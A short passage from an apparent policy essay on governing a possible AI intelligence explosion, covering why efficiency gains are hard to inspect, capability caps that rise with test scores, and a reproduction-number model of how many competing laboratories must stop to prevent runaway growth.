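The job would be harder than that figure suggests. Efficiency gains are mostly ideas and code inside a company, where an inspector would struggle to find them, and they save the company a great deal of money. Estimates of how fast efficiency is growing differ more than tenfold, so a regulator could hardly tell whether a 6 percent cut had happened.

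Ord warns that no local measurement can confirm or rule out an explosion, especially near the boundary between growth that fizzles out and growth that runs away. A government that waits for proof may wait too long. A monthly cap on capability could take effect without that proof, whenever scores rose too quickly. But the cap would give developers a reason to choose flattering tests or keep their best models from evaluators, which is another argument for having evaluators inside the companies.

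Competition remains the hardest objection, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. In the example with two laboratories, one stopping would be enough to prevent a runaway, since the other's reproduction number would fall back to 0.6. With twelve laboratories that each gain the same 0.5 in total from all the others, one stopping would lower the others' number only from 1.1 to about 1.05.
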